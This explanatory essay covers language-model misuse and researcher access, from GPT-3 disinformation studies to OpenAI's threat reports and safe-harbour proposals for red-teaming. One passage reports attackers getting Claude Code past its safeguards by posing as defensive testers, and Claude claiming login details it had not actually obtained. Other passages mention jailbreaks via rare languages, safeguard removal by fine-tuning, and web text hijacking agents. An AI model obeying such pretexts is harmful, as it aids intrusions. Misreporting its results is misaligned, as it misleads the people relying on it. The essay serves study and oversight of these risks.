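One obstacle to misuse was unreliable output. Even if a disinformation bot writes coherent text 99% of the time, someone still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. Brown and colleagues judged that the threat from less skilled groups was "not immediate", but they expected more consistent models to attract malicious users eventually.

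The fears were therefore based on what GPT-3 could write. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested this in 2020, with access from OpenAI. A year earlier, it had fine-tuned GPT-2 on the manifestos of white supremacist killers. The fine-tuning took 10 to 12 hours, and the model then wrote everything in the style of a manifesto. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that GPT-3 needed only a short prompt instead of fine-tuning.

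McGuffie and Newhouse first asked GPT-3 neutral questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built on messages from a supposed government insider. When they asked whether QAnon was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence. When they put three conspiratorial questions and answers at the start of the prompt and asked again, it answered yes. GPT-3 could also continue discussions from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, and write antisemitic comments in Russian from English instructions, though with more grammatical errors than in English. They took each example from the first or second attempt to avoid picking only the most impressive ones.

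In "The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models", Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse assessed whether text from GPT-3 could create a strong group identity, imitate the activity of a large movement, work in anonymous forums and pass on extremist narratives. They relied on their own expert judgement. They recommended a survey but didn't test the text on readers, so the study can't show that it would have radicalised anyone. They also thought that extremists' distrust of outsiders might make machine-written text less effective. They considered OpenAI's safeguards strong and were more worried about copies of GPT-3 without safeguards.

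CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* followed in May 2021. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, tried GPT-3 on six tasks from modern disinformation campaigns:

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
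| Manipulation | A news article rewritten to support a different view | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy narratives | Easily imitated QAnon's style, with unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Messages aimed at particular groups, for example by race or religion | Credible messages within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change people's opinions | Changed survey answers on two issues, with human help |

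The survey had about 1,700 participants (Infosecurity Magazine, 2021). The share opposed to sanctions on China doubled after people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected. In a later survey experiment in the United States, GPT-3's articles were in some conditions as persuasive as foreign propagandists' own work, if a person had edited the prompts or chosen among the outputs. Both studies showed the text directly to participants, so they didn't test whether a real campaign could get people to see it.

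CSET did not think GPT-3 could run a campaign alone. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes its conclusion that no existing system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that campaigned online during the 2016 US election. But GPT-3 could produce posts in bulk, and at OpenAI's prices $100 bought some 40,000 posts of 30 words each. CSET called a future of automated disinformation plausible but not inevitable. It recommended targeting the fake accounts that spread such messages instead of trying to identify who or what wrote them, because readers could hardly tell GPT-3's text from a person's.

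### What OpenAI reported in March 2022

OpenAI was still particularly focused on influence operations in October 2021, when it held a workshop on them with CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The workshop led to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). But by March 2022, when OpenAI published its lessons from running the API, it had concluded that misuse often differed from what it had feared most.

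OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model, but it also found people generating spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse it found, and the rest was more common than it had expected.

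OpenAI gave the total only as "hundreds", without a breakdown by type or the number of customers or requests, so the rate of misuse can't be calculated. For example, 300 offenders would be 1% of 30,000 developers but 0.01% of 3 million end users. OpenAI was still looking into sharing incident statistics, and its later counts of disrupted networks don't supply the missing figures.

In a pilot with a small number of customers, OpenAI found that limiting output length had little effect on violations. This is fair evidence about ordinary customers but weak evidence about propagandists, who are unlikely to have been among the few customers working closely with OpenAI.

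### Selection effects in misuse data

OpenAI could find misuse only by people who had access, and only if its staff or software looked for that kind of misuse and could recognise it. The misuse it found therefore does not show that propaganda was rarer than medical spam.

Spammers probably found it easier to get access than propagandists did. A Russian propaganda office would have been reluctant to fill in a form that asked for a LinkedIn profile, and OpenAI did not accept sign-ups from Russia or allow tweet generators. Someone selling diet pills could pose as a marketing firm, because writing advertisements was a common legitimate use of GPT-3. Spam is also easier to recognise than propaganda, because an advertisement for a miracle cure is suspicious by itself, whereas a paragraph against sanctions could be anyone's opinion.

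These differences can badly distort the record. For example, 100 propagandists and 100 medical spammers might want to use a model. If 20 of the propagandists get access and the provider catches a quarter of them, it finds 5. If 80 of the spammers get access and it catches three quarters, it finds 60. The provider has found far more spammers, although equal numbers wanted access and similar numbers remain undetected (15 propagandists and 20 spammers).

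OpenAI designed its early rules and detection around political content and malware, which should have made it more likely to find those than medical spam. It found medical spam anyway, which makes its surprise more credible. But it later adapted its detection to the cases it had found, which would have helped it find more of the same.

OpenAI can also reply that it doesn't need to know the rates. A single confirmed case proves that a kind of misuse exists, and a provider can then write a rule against it. McGuffie and Newhouse could test GPT-3 only on prompts they thought of, whereas thousands of customers tried things no researcher had considered. This is the best argument for learning from deployment, and the sexual stories in AI Dungeon support it, since neither the Middlebury researchers nor CSET's had looked for anything like them.

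Still, some of the surprises had been partly anticipated. OpenAI had prohibited spam on the day it launched the API, and Brown and colleagues had listed spam and phishing as potential misuses. OpenAI may have been surprised by the amount of medical spam, but a claim about the amount needs a total to compare it with. Racist role-play is a better example of a discovery. McGuffie and Newhouse had produced similar text, but they were thinking of recruiters, not people who wanted it for entertainment.

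### Influence operations since 2024

Influence operations take up much of OpenAI's later threat reports. This alone doesn't show that these operations became more common after 2022, because ChatGPT gave far more people access to OpenAI's models and OpenAI now has investigators who look for such campaigns. The reports do show that propagandists have used these models, which was still hypothetical in 2021.

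They also give some idea of how many people the propaganda reached. OpenAI rates operations on the Brookings Institution's six-point Breakout Scale. Category 1 operations stay on one platform, while category 4 operations have reached mainstream media. The ratings below come from OpenAI's February 2026 report, its separate accounts of Tech and Tariffs and Nine-emdash Line, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*, and CNA. The name Dark Clark appears in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

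| Operation | Reported | Evidence of reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs, from China | June 2026 | Activity on one platform, no wider spread | 1 |
| Nine-emdash Line, probably from China | October 2025 | Often no replies or reposts except from its own accounts | 2 |
| International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank run from Russia | August 2026 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers, but few views per post | Low 3 |
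| Trolling Stone, in support of an alleged Russian cult leader | February 2026 | Articles in regional Argentine news outlets | Low 4 |
| No Bell, probably from Russia | February 2026 | Articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Dark Clark, from Russia | October 2026 | Probably prompted comments by politicians in several countries | 5 |

CSET was right that governments and their contractors would be able to use such systems, and its advice to focus on accounts looks good in retrospect. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes seven tweets that an operator generated from a single prompt. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. The accounts that posted them had between 827 and more than 600,000 followers. The Stop News operation struggled to find an audience. The operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers,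 and none of its posts got more than four retweets, according to OpenAI (2025). The operation's 50 YouTube videos got about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them further.

Operations did better when they got longer articles into real news outlets. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically received fewer than ten reactions, but its articles appeared on Argentine news sites. No Bell published many of its articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no credible evidence that he existed. CNA reported that an Iranian operation OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven invented names.

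In 2022, OpenAI suspected that short posts were a greater risk than long articles. These cases suggest it changed its mind too readily, even if it was right to drop the limits on length. An operator could have got around those limits by writing an article in several pieces or using the model only to edit it.

CSET had imagined a machine writing text and a person selecting from it, but Dark Clark, the most successful operation, relied less on generated text than that. Its front was a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT for other work, including internal reports and forged leaks.

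OpenAI assigned all these ratings itself, and they cover only operations that it found and chose to publish. It began investigating No Bell after a tip from Meta, and might have missed the operation without it. Some operators tried to hide their use of ChatGPT by removing the long dashes common in its writing, which in one case left a garbled sentence. Investigators often link an account to a campaign by matching its generated text with posts online, and a more careful operator could rewrite the text enough to prevent a match.

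The best-funded campaigns may not need OpenAI's models. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports OpenAI read, described an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The operation also ran models on its own machines. OpenAI can't see the output of those models, so its cases may overrepresent operators who were careless or had no alternative.

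The same limitation makes the Middlebury study's main prediction almost impossible to check from OpenAI's data. McGuffie and Newhouse were most concerned about extremists with an unrestricted copy of GPT-3, and use of such a copy would not appear in OpenAI's logs. The nearest case in the February 2026 report is Trolling Stone, in which some accounts wrote promotional material for women's groups offering yoga and shamanism, which outside reports had described as a way of recruiting for the alleged cult. OpenAI could not confirm what the material was for.

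### Fraud and espionage

Brown and colleagues had expected language models to make fraud cheaper. OpenAI's case studies support this, though much of the help fraudsters got was clerical. Operation Date Bait, a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, used social media advertisements to attract Indonesian men to a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked what kind of woman they wanted and sent them to Telegram. There, scammers and automated software persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

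The scammers also asked ChatGPT to analyse their accounts, update their website and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. In another scam, fake law firms offered to recover money lost to fraud, and most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims. A request to translate a polite email contains nothing for a content filter to catch. If most criminal use looks like this, a provider will notice fraudsters who describe their work openly but miss many others.

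In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The attackers had divided the operation into small tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

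The Middlebury and CSET studies covered only what a model could write, so they didn't predict this. Brown and colleagues came closer by arguing that state-backed groups would take more interest once models became reliable. Claude was still not fully reliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results, much as the owner of the imaginary disinformation bot would have had to check its posts. But by 2025 a model could carry out most of an intrusion between one check and the next.

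### Attachment to chatbots

OpenAI banned open-ended chatbots in 2021 partly because it predicted that people would become attached to them. Users can become attached without breaking any rule, and affectionate conversation would not trigger a filter for hate or violence. The ban also kept most such products from launching, so OpenAI had little chance to observe attachment among its customers' users. Its lessons of March 2022 don't mention attachment, but that is weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated. Some users of Project December, which escaped the rule for a year, did become attached to their bots.

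ChatGPT later gave hundreds of millions of people an open-ended chatbot. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as did 0.03% of messages. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. If they wrote no more messages than other users, roughly one in five of their messages showed these signs.

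These figures have denominators, unlike the "hundreds of actors" of 2022. They still depend on how OpenAI distinguishes dependent users from fond ones, and a slightly different definition could easily double or halve such a small percentage. A weekly rate also doesn't show whether the same people stay attached for months or different people are attached briefly.

As predicted, people do become attached to chatbots, and in absolute terms many have. It is less clear whether this does enough harm to justify the old ban. Joshua Barbeau felt that talking to a simulation of his dead fiancée had helped him. In March 2025, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 people. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have talked to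 it more.

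## Outside researchers' access and the charge of commercial control

Most of the evidence about misuse of hosted models comes from the companies that host them, because only they have the logs. Outside researchers can test the models only in the ways the provider allows. Critics of API-gated deployment say it protects the provider's business more than the public and makes the models hard to study scientifically.

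### Revenue and the Microsoft licence

OpenAI openly acknowledged its commercial motive. In a Q&A, it gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing its models, listing revenue first and misuse third. It also described commercial products as one way to make sure it had "enough funding to succeed".

On 22 September 2020, about three months after the API launched, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services. OpenAI presented the licence as part of a partnership announced the year before and assured API customers that they would keep their access. Other companies needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on GPT-3, but OpenAI's announcement of the licence did not mention any review of what Microsoft would build.

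OpenAI could reply that licensing GPT-3 to one company is very different from publishing it. Microsoft was a known partner with a contract and a reputation to protect, and the licence did not give anonymous spammers access to the model. This is a good answer on misuse, but universities can also sign contracts. Meta gave researchers OPT-175B's weights on that basis, whereas OpenAI offered academics an API.

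Critics also point to ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot that OpenAI released fifteen months after cutting off Project December. No outside body had to approve it. The release didn't break OpenAI's own rules, because by then the company had stopped reviewing anyone's applications. There is also no evidence that it had refused customers' chatbots to keep the market for itself. But the developers it refused had lost more than a year in a market that OpenAI then entered with great success.

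Bucknall and Trager observed that gating makes it much easier to prevent misuse and also makes models easier to sell. Because a company could offer an API for either reason, its decision to do so is weak evidence of either motive. Restrictions that serve only one purpose are stronger evidence, and several of them affect researchers.

### Applying to the company for access

In September 2020 OpenAI said it was starting its academic access programme with "a very limited number of researchers", although tens of thousands of people had applied. Four days later it gave the same rough figure for applications to the API as a whole, so some of these applicants may not have been academics. The programme's first results came from the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

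OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation, which was likely to find faults in GPT-3. But OpenAI was choosing both the researchers and the topics for studies of its own model.

When the waitlist ended in November 2021, researchers in supported countries could sign up and pay. From March 2022 they could also apply for subsidised credits to study topics such as bias and misuse, and OpenAI invited outsiders to help study how its programming model Codex might affect jobs. By then the main obstacles were money and the usage policy, at least for researchers who needed only the model's text output.

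OpenAI's Researcher Access Program currently offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year and can't be kept by researchers who move to another university. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and particularly wants to help researchers with little funding. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* explains that the company checks whether an applicant is genuine and whether the proposal fits the programme's priorities.

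API credits are little help in studying how models work "mechanistically", which is one of the programme's areas of interest. Researchers can examine the internals of OpenAI's open-weight models without credits.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. It offers 100,000 researchers free use of advanced models through 2027, and each can invite four collaborators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Research Information's *OpenAI launches free ChatGPT programme for 100,000 researchers* reports that the first 10,000 would come from selected institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study in the United States and the École normale supérieure in France.

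This offer is generous compared with the 2020 programme, but it has a different purpose. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* addresses scientists, mathematicians and engineers who want to use the models in their own work. The offer greatly benefits a chemist who needs help with a calculation, but someone studying why the model makes mistakes in chemistry gets free conversations with it and no access to its internals.

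### The withdrawal of Codex

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting Codex. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer-science preprints written since August 2021 with "Codex" in their abstracts. It calls this an undercount because it leaves out papers published elsewhere or still in progress. Some of the 96 may only have mentioned Codex, so "about a hundred" is a safer estimate than the "hundreds" of papers that AI Snake Oil also claimed were affected.

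After OpenAI withdrew Codex, nobody could rerun the experiments in the papers, although researchers who had saved the model's outputs could still share them. If a later researcher ran one of the experiments with a newer model and got a different result, they could not tell whether the original paper was mistaken or the models differed.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it said would give better results. AI Snake Oil replied that GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings. This disagreement hardly matters for replication, because a scientist checking a published result needs the same model, even if a newer one performs better.

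After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex "for a limited period of time", without saying how long. It also offered fixed versions of newer models but maintained each for only three months, often less time than a journal takes to review a paper.

Safety concerns do not easily explain why OpenAI withdrew Codex at three days' notice while continuing to sell a model it considered better at the same work. Cost is a more likely reason. Running an old model for a few researchers takes processors that could serve paying customers, and a company has no duty to keep doing so forever. But OpenAI could have given a year's notice, or offered the weights to a university on condition that it not share them.

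### What researchers can learn from each kind of access

The model behind a hosted product may change, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the product may also combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, so researchers can't be sure which part caused an answer. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they could not explain why GPT-3 was so much worse than OPT-175B at recognising hate speech.

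Generated text alone also omits information the model has calculated. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a woman who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model reflects how the physical world works, a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to "leaves" and "water". If these were 0.2% and 0.01%, a researcher with access only to generated text would see "leaves" about once in 500 attempts and "water" about once in 10,000. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of these figures, would let the researcher compare the two words almost immediately.

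The table shows how the possible questions change with access.

| Access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Can the model write a convincing false news story? | How probable other answers were |
| Log-probabilities of chosen words | Does the model give "leaves" a higher probability than "water"? | Which internal calculations produced the difference |
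| Fine-tuning through an API | Can a customer train away the model's safeguards? | What changed inside the model |
| Weights | Which internal calculations produce an answer? | Whether the training data contained the answer |
| Weights, training data and saved stages of training | When did the model learn something, and from which texts? | Whether another training run would turn out the same way |

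Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 that lets researchers get the probability of any word they choose. In this respect, the early APIs were better for science than later ones. GPT-3 also originally lacked the extra components that now make results hard to interpret.

Generated text is enough for some purposes. Readers can check a mathematical proof from a hosted model without knowing how the model works. A single harmful answer shows that the model can produce one. A study of how ChatGPT affects its users should use ChatGPT, because a model with few users would be a poor substitute.

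For most other research, Michaelov and colleagues recommend using an open-weight model where possible, and would let reviewers reject papers that use a closed one without addressing these problems. That seems too strict for a new field in which the most capable models are often closed, but their request that researchers record the model's version and the date of each experiment takes almost no effort to meet. Co-author Catherine Arnett works at EleutherAI, which publishes open models.

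*Interpreting Docstrings Without Common Sense*, by a philosopher and a computer scientist at Canadian universities, argued more broadly that Codex and GPT-3 suffered from "the usual deficiencies of closed science".

### The case for the providers

The API let small teams, such as those at Middlebury and CSET, experiment with GPT-3, a model that few universities could have run themselves in 2020. The hundred or so papers on Codex also support the providers' case, since an API had made that research possible in about a year and a half.

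Researchers have used APIs to expose weaknesses in the safeguards that hosting is supposed to protect, without needing a copy of the weights. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists studies that got around safeguards by writing prompts in less common languages, and others that removed them by fine-tuning a model through its provider's own service.

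Open release also has drawbacks. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) warned in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that someone could obtain a model through a broad release, even one meant for researchers, and deploy it without the necessary safeguards. Published weights don't guarantee replication either. A website may replace or remove the file, and the same weights can give different results on different hardware, so researchers still have to keep their own copy and describe their equipment.

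The argument from cost has become weaker. Several companies now run open-weight models cheaply for others, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service, gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models. Researchers can therefore study a model's internals without possessing its weights, and a closed provider could offer similar access through an API.

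Providers have reason to hesitate to share the extra information, because it can reveal trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Security and commercial secrecy are as hard to separate here as in OpenAI's ban on training competing models.

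### Stanford's review board

Liang and colleagues at Stanford University published their proposal on 17 May 2022, about two weeks before the joint statement. They objected to each developer deciding alone how to release its models. At the time, EleutherAI published its weights, OpenAI offered an API, Microsoft gave API access to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models.

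They proposed a review board of developers, academics and members of civil society. A developer would announce which models it could offer, and a researcher would submit a two- to three-page proposal stating what access the project needed and how it would handle the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal, and the board would recommend approval, rejection or delay. The developer would make the final decision, but any departure from the board's recommendation would be public.

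The board would thus have had influence but no power to enforce its decisions, so a company that feared an embarrassing study could have rejected it and accepted some bad publicity. Still, the researcher would have received a reasoned opinion from people outside the company, which OpenAI's application forms did not provide. Liang and colleagues hoped that many such decisions would produce general norms, much as courts develop law case by case.

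No board of this kind seems to have taken control of access to the leading models. In 2024, Liang and Bommasani, with Longpre and colleagues, again proposed that independent bodies decide which researchers get access. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described outsiders' access to advanced models as being at the developer's discretion.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

A researcher who has an account can lose it by testing the model's safeguards. Someone has to ask a model how to make a weapon to find out whether it will explain, and the provider's monitoring may not distinguish this person from one who wants the weapon. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image company Midjourney had each suspended accounts during research in the public interest, with Midjourney doing so most often. Longpre's group withheld most details to protect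 the researchers, so outsiders can't judge those cases. The group also acknowledged that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

They also reported that some researchers chose less dangerous topics, or showed their findings only to close colleagues, because they didn't know what a company would tolerate. Applicants without contacts at a company might never get an answer from its access programme. These observations came from informal discussions among people who already did such research. The discussions left out anyone the rules had put off entirely, so they may understate the deterrent effect.

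Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and offers an appeal if it does.

The technical commitment matters more day to day, since a company can close an account much more easily than it can sue. It is also harder to keep, because anyone can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or a US government programme for sharing AI resources could vet researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys and answer for misuse by the people it approved. Alternatively, the company could judge a researcher's conduct afterwards, though that might be too late for the most dangerous topics.

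Longpre and colleagues examined seven companies and found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They found none at Cohere, although it had a programme for researchers.

In response to a pre-publication draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encouraged protection for research on computer security but not yet for research on AI safety.

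In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, published a standard text that other companies can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service and to support them if someone else sues. HackerOne named well-known customers in its announcement, including Anthropic, but did not say that any of them had adopted the text. CyberScoop linked the text to a US Justice Department policy, announced four years earlier, of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main federal law against hacking. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

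### Outside evaluators since 2025

Companies invite some outsiders to test models before release. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as log-probabilities. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all of the model's internals and fine-tune it. Time also matters, because a short test may miss a dangerous ability if nobody has time to find the right prompt. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

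The three levels are meant to match different standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock and colleagues would use black-box access for minor updates and keep white-box access for models whose abilities have increased sharply. To reduce the danger of leaks, companies could record everything evaluators do and give them accounts that expire automatically. This would take staff time, and a longer test might delay a release.

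Investigators have a similar problem after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator typically starts with only the model's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and needs the provider's cooperation to see more. A business that built a product on the model may have more evidence than the regulator, because it can keep its own logs.

### Unsolicited safety testing

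OpenAI now pays for some of the research that its critics wanted it to protect. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that rewards people who find, for example, website text that can take control of a user's AI agent and make it leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. General jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, don't qualify. But OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join.

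OpenAI's usage policy, in the version effective from 20 November 2026, forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and, separately, "circumventing our safeguards". It does not define "unsolicited". The policy allows model evaluation and benchmarking within its limits on training competing models, so researchers may presumably measure how often a model makes errors in French, but not try, uninvited, a hundred ways to make it describe a nerve agent.

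OpenAI's rules for its security bug bounty seem more permissive. In a copy from November 2025, OpenAI promises safe harbour for research on "model issues", including jailbreaks, if researchers follow the bounty's rules. It also says that these rules override any conflicting agreements. A researcher who follows them might therefore be protected even without an invitation to test, but would be relying on one OpenAI document to override another. Researchers must also keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI allows its release, which the company aims to do within 90 days.

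The ban has a legitimate use because it stops attackers from escaping punishment by calling themselves testers. OpenAI could achieve this with a narrower rule that prohibits dangerous testing outside a published procedure and states plainly that people who follow the procedure will keep their accounts. Under the present wording, researchers who lose their accounts can appeal only to OpenAI.

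## What the joint statement of June 2022 recommended

The joint statement of 2 June 2022 by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs makes seven recommendations in fewer than 500 words. Its three headings are "Prohibit misuse", "Mitigate unintentional harm" and "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders".

### Origin and stated scope

The document names the three companies but no individual authors, and none of the companies seems to have published an account of how it was drafted. OpenAI probably coordinated it, since organisations wanting to take part were asked to write to an OpenAI address. Some of the examples also fit OpenAI's models. Codex could produce insecure code, which is one of the weaknesses mentioned, and OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on human feedback.

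The idea that leading developers should set norms predates the joint statement. Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022) quotes a 2021 article by Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, who thought such developers had a "unique ability and responsibility" to do so.

OpenAI introduced the recommendations as "preliminary" and applicable to any organisation developing or deploying large language models. The three companies were more cautious in the statement itself, where they based the principles on their experience of selling access through an API and hoped these would also be useful to companies that open-sourced their models or used them internally. They expected the recommendations to "change significantly over time".

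Most of the recommendations suit other kinds of release. EleutherAI could test a model and document its faults as well as OpenAI could, but it had less power to enforce a usage policy, as a case from the same month showed. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously toxic board on 4chan. His bots then posted there about 30,000 times during two separate 24-hour periods, CSET reported. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which quickly restricted access to it, but EleutherAI could not cut off his use of GPT-J the way an API provider could have by cancelling his key.

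### Firm and optional wording

Nothing in the statement is legally binding, but some of its wording is firmer than the rest:

| Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Instructions such as "publish", "build" and "document" | The seven main recommendations |
| "Should" | Naming fields that need extra scrutiny, banning unsuitable high-risk uses, giving safety advice for each model and use, and setting standards for labellers' working conditions |
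| "Best practices include" | Evaluating models, reducing bias in training data, and learning from human feedback |
| "May include" | Rate limits, content filters, application approval and monitoring |

A provider therefore needs some system for enforcing its rules but can choose which one. It could limit each key to 60 requests a minute, do nothing else and still claim to follow the recommendation. For the same reason, OpenAI could stop reviewing applications five months later without contradicting it.

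### Prohibiting misuse

The first recommendation is to publish a usage policy that forbids material harm, for example through spam, fraud or astroturfing. The policy should also ban unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by race, religion or other protected characteristics. This is the easiest recommendation to check, because anyone can read the policy. It is harder to tell whether the policy is strict enough, because the three companies didn't define "material harm" or list the fields that need extra scrutiny. A provider could therefore name only one field.

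Someone also has to decide what counts as a violation. In the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode* (13 June 2022), Chris Potts of Stanford imagined using a model to share what he thought was vital information about world events. Someone else might call this astroturfing and demand that the provider stop it. The three companies did not say who should settle such a dispute, so presumably the provider would. Percy Liang, Potts's guest, compared the problem to content moderation and expected imperfect results.

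Outsiders can check only part of a provider's enforcement. A customer who sends too many requests will hit a rate limit, and one who submits forbidden text can see whether a filter blocks it. Outsiders mostly can't see monitoring until the provider closes an account, and even then they can't tell how many similar accounts it missed.

### Mitigating unintentional harm

The companies recommended acting in advance against harmful model behaviour. Their examples were "comprehensive model evaluation", reducing sources of bias in training data, and learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

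Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs didn't explain how much testing would be comprehensive. Primer, which makes language software for analysts, had tested, among other things, whether its models worked less well on non-Western names. Its director of science, John Bohannon, told Tech Brew in *How three startups working with large language models are thinking about ethics* (2022) that they had found very little bias. He didn't know whether this was because the models were good enough for their tasks or because the test wasn't sensitive enough. A provider could evaluate its model in good faith and be left with the same doubt.

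Outsiders can look for bias in a model's answers, but they usually can't inspect the training data. Thomas Wolf, a co-leader of BigScience, complained in WHYY's *As AI language skills grow, so do scientists' concerns* (2022) that OpenAI neither explained in detail how it had filtered GPT-3's data nor let outside researchers see the filtered data. Those researchers therefore had no direct way to check whether OpenAI had minimised the sources of bias. Liang also doubted how far human feedback could make a model safe, telling Potts that people can train a model to stop doing one bad thing and then find it doing another.

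The joint statement also recommended that providers document known weaknesses and give advice on using each model safely. But a provider that tests little will know of few weaknesses, and outsiders can't tell which known ones it left out. Even incomplete documentation would have improved on common practice. By July 2022, people had shared more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face but only about 25,000 model cards, the voluntary documents in which developers describe a model and its biases.

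### Collaborating with stakeholders

The recommendation to build teams with diverse backgrounds and "solicit broad input" is the vaguest of the seven. A provider could claim to have met the standard for broad input after consulting ten customers. VentureBeat said the recommendations under this heading might be the hardest to follow, and pointed to Google's dismissal of the people who had led its AI ethics team.

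The joint statement also recommended that providers publish what they learn about safety and misuse, as OpenAI had done in March. Outsiders can see that a company has published something, but the company chooses which lessons to include and when to release them.

The recommendation on labour gives the most concrete example, the right of labellers to opt out of a task, but the three companies specified no other standard for contractors. They didn't mention pay, workload or counselling, all of which Sama and its workers in Kenya later disagreed about. An outsider would need the contracts or the workers' help to check any of these conditions.

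### Five supporting comments

OpenAI published the statement with comments from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, John Bansemer of CSET, and Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. All five were favourable, but none included a promise to follow the recommendations.

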